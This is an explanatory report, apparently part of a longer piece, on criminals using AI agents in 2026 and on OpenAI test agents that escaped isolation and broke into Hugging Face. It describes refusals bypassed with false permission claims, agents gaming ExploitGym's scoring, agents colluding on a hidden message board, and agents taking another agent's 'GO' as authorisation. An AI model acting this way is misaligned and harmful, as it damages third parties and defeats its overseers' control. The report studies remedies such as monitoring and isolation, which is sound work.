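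Claude helped this attacker explore networks and find the domain controllers, file servers and backup servers, much as Cursor's agent did for Aurora. It also helped steal data, which no published evidence shows Aurora's agent doing. At one company, the attacker asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them and picked out the main live database and the store of clients' documents. At the attacker's request, it prepared copies of two databases, transferred one to the attacker's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server.

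In another break-in, Claude refused to continue because it recognised that the system was live and had no confirmation that the owner had agreed to a test. The attacker opened a new session, claimed to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied. Aurora's operator overcame refusals in the same way.

Claude also made a serious mistake at an Australian energy utility. When it could not change the firewall's settings in the usual way, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, after which the firewall became unreachable. Help Net Security reports no effect on the energy supply, but the failure could have drawn attention to the intrusion. The AI-assisted work also left descriptions and labels in victims' systems that could have given the attacker away.

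The second attacker Gambit described ran an operation called Zerofot, which searched the internet for passwords and keys that people had accidentally left exposed. The operator built its main program with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and told Codex that the work was for an authorised hacking contest. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, the program collected 2,975 working keys and passwords from 1,742 machines. Some gave access to AI services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and criminals can use such stolen keys to run agents at someone else's expense.

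The third operation used RAGE, a set of attack programs that a language model seems to have largely written. RAGE takes over poorly protected servers and uses them to mine cryptocurrency for its operator. While it runs, the operator consults a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on managing the captured machines. In one case, the operator found a key to the victim's cloud systems on an exposed server. Help Net Security does not report how much the operator earned.

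### Comparison with Aurora

The table separates what criminals achieved from what AI is known to have added, because none of the reports compares the same criminals with and without AI.

| Case | Where AI helped | Human direction | Proven gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Exploring networks and gaining permissions | Close: a person set tasks and placed the ransomware | Agents gained control of some networks, according to Sophos; no ransom traced to their work |
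| Malware laboratory | Building and testing tools | Close: people reviewed and revised the work | Nearly 80 modules, whose success is unconfirmed |
| FortiBleed | Building tools, planning attacks, looking for flaws | Close: a team of more than 20 | 354 domains taken over and at least 12 ransomware attacks; AI's share unknown |
| JADEPUFFER | Every stage that Sysdig observed | Little visible, but the instructions are unknown | Encrypted and deleted data; no known payment |
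| FulcrumSec | Analysing stolen data and writing to victims | Unknown | A more convincing threat; no known increase in payments |
| DragonForce | Legal threats, according to GuidePoint Security | Unknown | None |
| Suspected Gentlemen affiliate | Exploring networks, choosing and copying data | Close: the attacker asked questions and gave orders | At least one stolen database; no known payment |
| Zerofot | Building the search program | A person gave the coding agents instructions | 2,975 working keys and passwords |
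| RAGE | Writing the attack programs and advising the operator | The operator received the advice | Access to at least one victim's cloud systems; income unknown |

Aurora falls between JADEPUFFER's apparent autonomy and the laboratory's use of AI as a development aid. OODA Loop compares its records to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call". The comparison fits the agent's ability to suggest the next step, but the orders about avoiding detection suggest a more experienced operator.

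Zerofot has the clearest measured result because the keys came directly from a program that AI helped write. A competent programmer could have written a similar program without AI, though perhaps more slowly. In the other cases, the proven gain is mostly access or damage. None of the reports traces a particular ransom payment to a model's help.

The selection of cases also limits the comparison. Security companies tend to write about attacks new enough to attract attention, and AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, not as typical misuse. The table is therefore better evidence of what criminals can do with AI than of how many of them do it.

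### Do the sophisticated groups use AI to negotiate?

Uren concludes that technically minded ransomware criminals use AI to hack, while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. The lone hacker who broke into Mexican government agencies, the hacker in Ethiopia and the operator of JADEPUFFER got deep into their victims' systems but struggled to make money. FulcrumSec and DragonForce steal data, negotiate and sometimes get paid. Uren also points out that victims pay less often than they used to. A group can respond by attacking more companies, as INC and Lynx do, or by putting more pressure on each victim, as FulcrumSec does.

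GuidePoint Security's figures for Qilin, the group that claimed the most victims in the second quarter of 2026, show why pressing harder could be worth the effort. The payments are those that investigators traced on the Bitcoin ledger or by other means. The last row divides their total by the number of victims on Qilin's leak site.

| Qilin | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
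| Victims claimed on the leak site | 326 | 659 |
| Payments identified | 65 | 43 |
| Average payment | $413,000 | $463,000 |
| Total payments | $26.8 million | $19.9 million |
| Total payments per claimed victim | About $82,000 | About $30,000 |

Qilin claimed twice as many victims but received about a quarter less money. At the 2026 average, 15 more payments would have made up the difference. The last row is only a rough measure, because leak sites miss many victims and some payments come months after the attack. But the fall is large enough to suggest that a group with hundreds of victims could gain more by persuading a few more of them to pay than by breaking into hundreds of other organizations.

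Aurora does not fit Uren's conclusion. It has its own ransomware, a leak site, affiliates and a way to launder payments, so it is sophisticated in the business sense relevant to Uren's argument. But the documented use of AI in its attacks was for hacking, and CloudSEK reported no AI in the one Aurora negotiation it read. Uren wrote in July, six weeks before the Aurora reports.

FortiBleed also complicates Uren's conclusion. TOXMAN negotiated ransoms for two established groups and built AI tools for hacking. SOCRadar found that TOXMAN repeatedly used Yandex Translate, an ordinary translation website, including for Russian text that resembled negotiation messages. TOXMAN may also have drafted messages with a language model, but the evidence that TOXMAN used AI for hacking is clearer. Uren acknowledges that INC and Lynx use AI for hacking, so the conclusion is broader than the argument for it.

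Aurora's negotiators may have used AI without leaving a trace in the published records. Cursor is a coding tool, and someone who wanted help with a threatening letter could have used a chatbot on another computer. Aurora's listing for Bayou Title sorted the records it claimed to have stolen by year and type. A model can produce that kind of summary quickly, but a person could have written it in an afternoon, so the listing is poor evidence for or against the use of AI.

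A simpler explanation is that criminals use AI for whatever takes them the most work. FulcrumSec gets in through exposed passwords and keys, then has terabytes of unfamiliar data to understand. Aurora's operator started with a working login but still needed an administrator's account before the group could demand a large ransom. If so, a group might use AI for hacking one year and negotiation the next without becoming more sophisticated.

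Hacking and negotiation are also harder to separate than Uren's conclusion implies. In GuidePoint Security's experience, victims are more willing to pay when attackers have destroyed their backups and left them no other way to recover. Aurora's hackers told an agent to find the backup servers. If the criminals then deleted Pellworth's backups, that would put more pressure on Carla to pay than any well-written message could.

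## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Aurora and the other criminals had used AI to get what they wanted, but nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents to test its own models.

### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. For each task, an agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent should have worked alone in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it applies to customers' sessions because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

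ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other on an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later found that they had instead hoped to find data there showing how the test was scored. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this,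 so the break-in did not help them.

### The figure of 700 agents

News reports of nearly 700 attackers are based on this investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

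Techzine's *700 OpenAI agents were behind the hacking incident at Hugging Face*, which draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the estimate of 700 agents. The figure is so far well supported, but the articles that repeat it did not count the agents independently. "Agent" here means one run of a model on one task. The 700 were runs of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use, and an internal research model that did most of the damage.

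Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the attackers, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). That would average about 25 per agent, though a few agents did far more than the rest. Most of the commands in Aurora's sessions also failed.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the researchers write that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier training runs or OpenAI's response to the incident.

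### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of these dates:

- 26 May: By this date, agents in a training run had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents at around the same time.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided that they did not need to stop the run.
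- 5 July: Staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.
- 8 July: Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them.
- 11–13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.
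- 19 July: An alert about OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that led to the agents.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected them with the break-in and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI admitted its part publicly.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for several other internal systems. Less than 13 hours after getting into their first server, they had administrator-level access in several parts of the network.

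In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) reported no evidence that the attackers had altered its public models and datasets. The agents also used accounts at four other online services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the intrusion into OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had detected and announced the break-in to its own systems three days before OpenAI's alert. The companies connected the two incidents when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

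Hugging Face had used AI to detect the intrusion, but the commercial models it first tried refused to help analyse the attackers' logs. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. The students in the cyber defence competition had met similar refusals, though not during a real attack.

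OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident was possibly the first of its kind and argued that every defender needs broad access to AI. The trouble with the logs supports that argument, though Hugging Face, which distributes open models, also has a commercial interest in it.

### The delay to Astra

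OpenAI was already preparing its next model, Astra. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

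OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's safety rules required a pause once a model reached the critical level, so Astra might have caused a delay even without the break-in. But *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to secure the training systems. The break-in therefore probably affected at least the timing.

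OpenAI also stresses that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. That statement covers only Astra and only that attack. On 19 July, agents running another model in Astra's family found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

The large training run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra, which the incident had delayed, had reached the critical level, but judged its safeguards good enough for release with tighter limits on advanced security work.

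### Questions from Congress

On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that, in a separate letter, 19 members asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange the hearings.

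House Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI 23 questions, asking when the company had learned of the break-in, whether Hugging Face had noticed it first, whether anyone had warned of the risk and whether OpenAI had been monitoring the agents. They also asked for the logs and for the number of times in the past year that an internal agent had exceeded its permissions. The deadline was 24 August. OpenAI's technical report, published two days later, answers several of the questions about dates, models and monitoring.

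The letter to Anthropic concerned break-ins by Claude models into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The break-ins happened during security tests run by an outside firm, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test environment was connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not.

Anthropic classified these incidents as operational failures because the models had wrongly believed that the internet they saw was simulated. House Democrats (2026) asked how Anthropic knew what the models had believed. They pointed out that the evidence seemed to be the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic's own research had found to be an incomplete guide to what drives a model.

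The letters describe only some of the known incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Misuse and agents acting on their own

Aurora's operator chose the victims and deceived the agent, which did roughly what it was told. Even JADEPUFFER's agent, which seems to have carried out its attack alone, worked for a criminal who wanted a ransom. People at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice programs, but the agents chose to attack Hugging Face on their own.

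The agents also knew more about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. During the main part of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board participated. Some refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

| | What the agents were told | Who chose the real victim |
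|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A criminal said the attack was a test | The criminal |
| Anthropic's three incidents | The testers wrongly said there was no internet access | The models, apparently believing that the target was simulated |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI set a task on practice programs | The agents, many of which knew that the target was real |

OpenAI's decisions contributed to the attack, although no outside attacker directed the agents. The company had trained the internal model to be persistent, given it tasks that may have been impossible and run it with fewer safeguards. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar cheating. The lawmakers' question about negligence is therefore reasonable, even though nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack.

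In both cases, an agent accepted permission from someone who had no right to give it, either Aurora's operator or another agent. At Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

### Which remedies fit which problem

Suppose Pellworth's own developers ask an agent to fetch a technical drawing from a supplier. The supplier's website is down, so the agent finds a leaked password online and uses it to break into the supplier's network. An identity check would find nothing wrong with the developers, and banning them would punish people who only asked for a drawing. To prevent the break-in, they would need an agent that stops and reports that the website is down, or a system that blocks the agent from accessing the supplier's network.

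| Remedy | Misuse, as by Aurora | Agents acting on their own, as at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Helps | Does not help, because the user is honest |
| Refusing harmful requests whatever their stated purpose | Helps | Helps little, because the original task may be legitimate |
| Isolating the agent | Does not help if the criminal controls its connections | Helps |
| Rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible | Helps little | Helps |
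| Training agents to distrust unverified permission | Helps against a lying user | Helps against other agents |
| Monitoring sessions and stopping dangerous ones | Helps | Helps |
| Secure logins, quick updates and alerts at the victim | Helps | Helps |

OpenAI tests for the two problems separately because progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal may ask repeatedly, as Aurora's operator did. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in five attempts would succeed about 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol.

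OpenAI gave the models very hard ExploitGym tasks to see whether they would, on their own, attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a rare behaviour can be absent from a test and still appear in a large run. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 300 of every 10,000 agents.

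Monitoring applies to both problems but is easier for a company's own agents. OpenAI knew that nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, so an employee who saw the sessions could have stopped them without asking anyone. An employee who saw Aurora's sessions would first have had to find out whether the victim had agreed to a test.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system did not cover these tests, and OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring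 adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Better isolation would also have helped, but researchers told Axios that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

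A stolen or leaked password works equally well for a criminal and a runaway agent, so the victim's defences matter in either case. The intruders spread through Hugging Face's network over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. If OpenAI had reviewed those sessions promptly, it could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.
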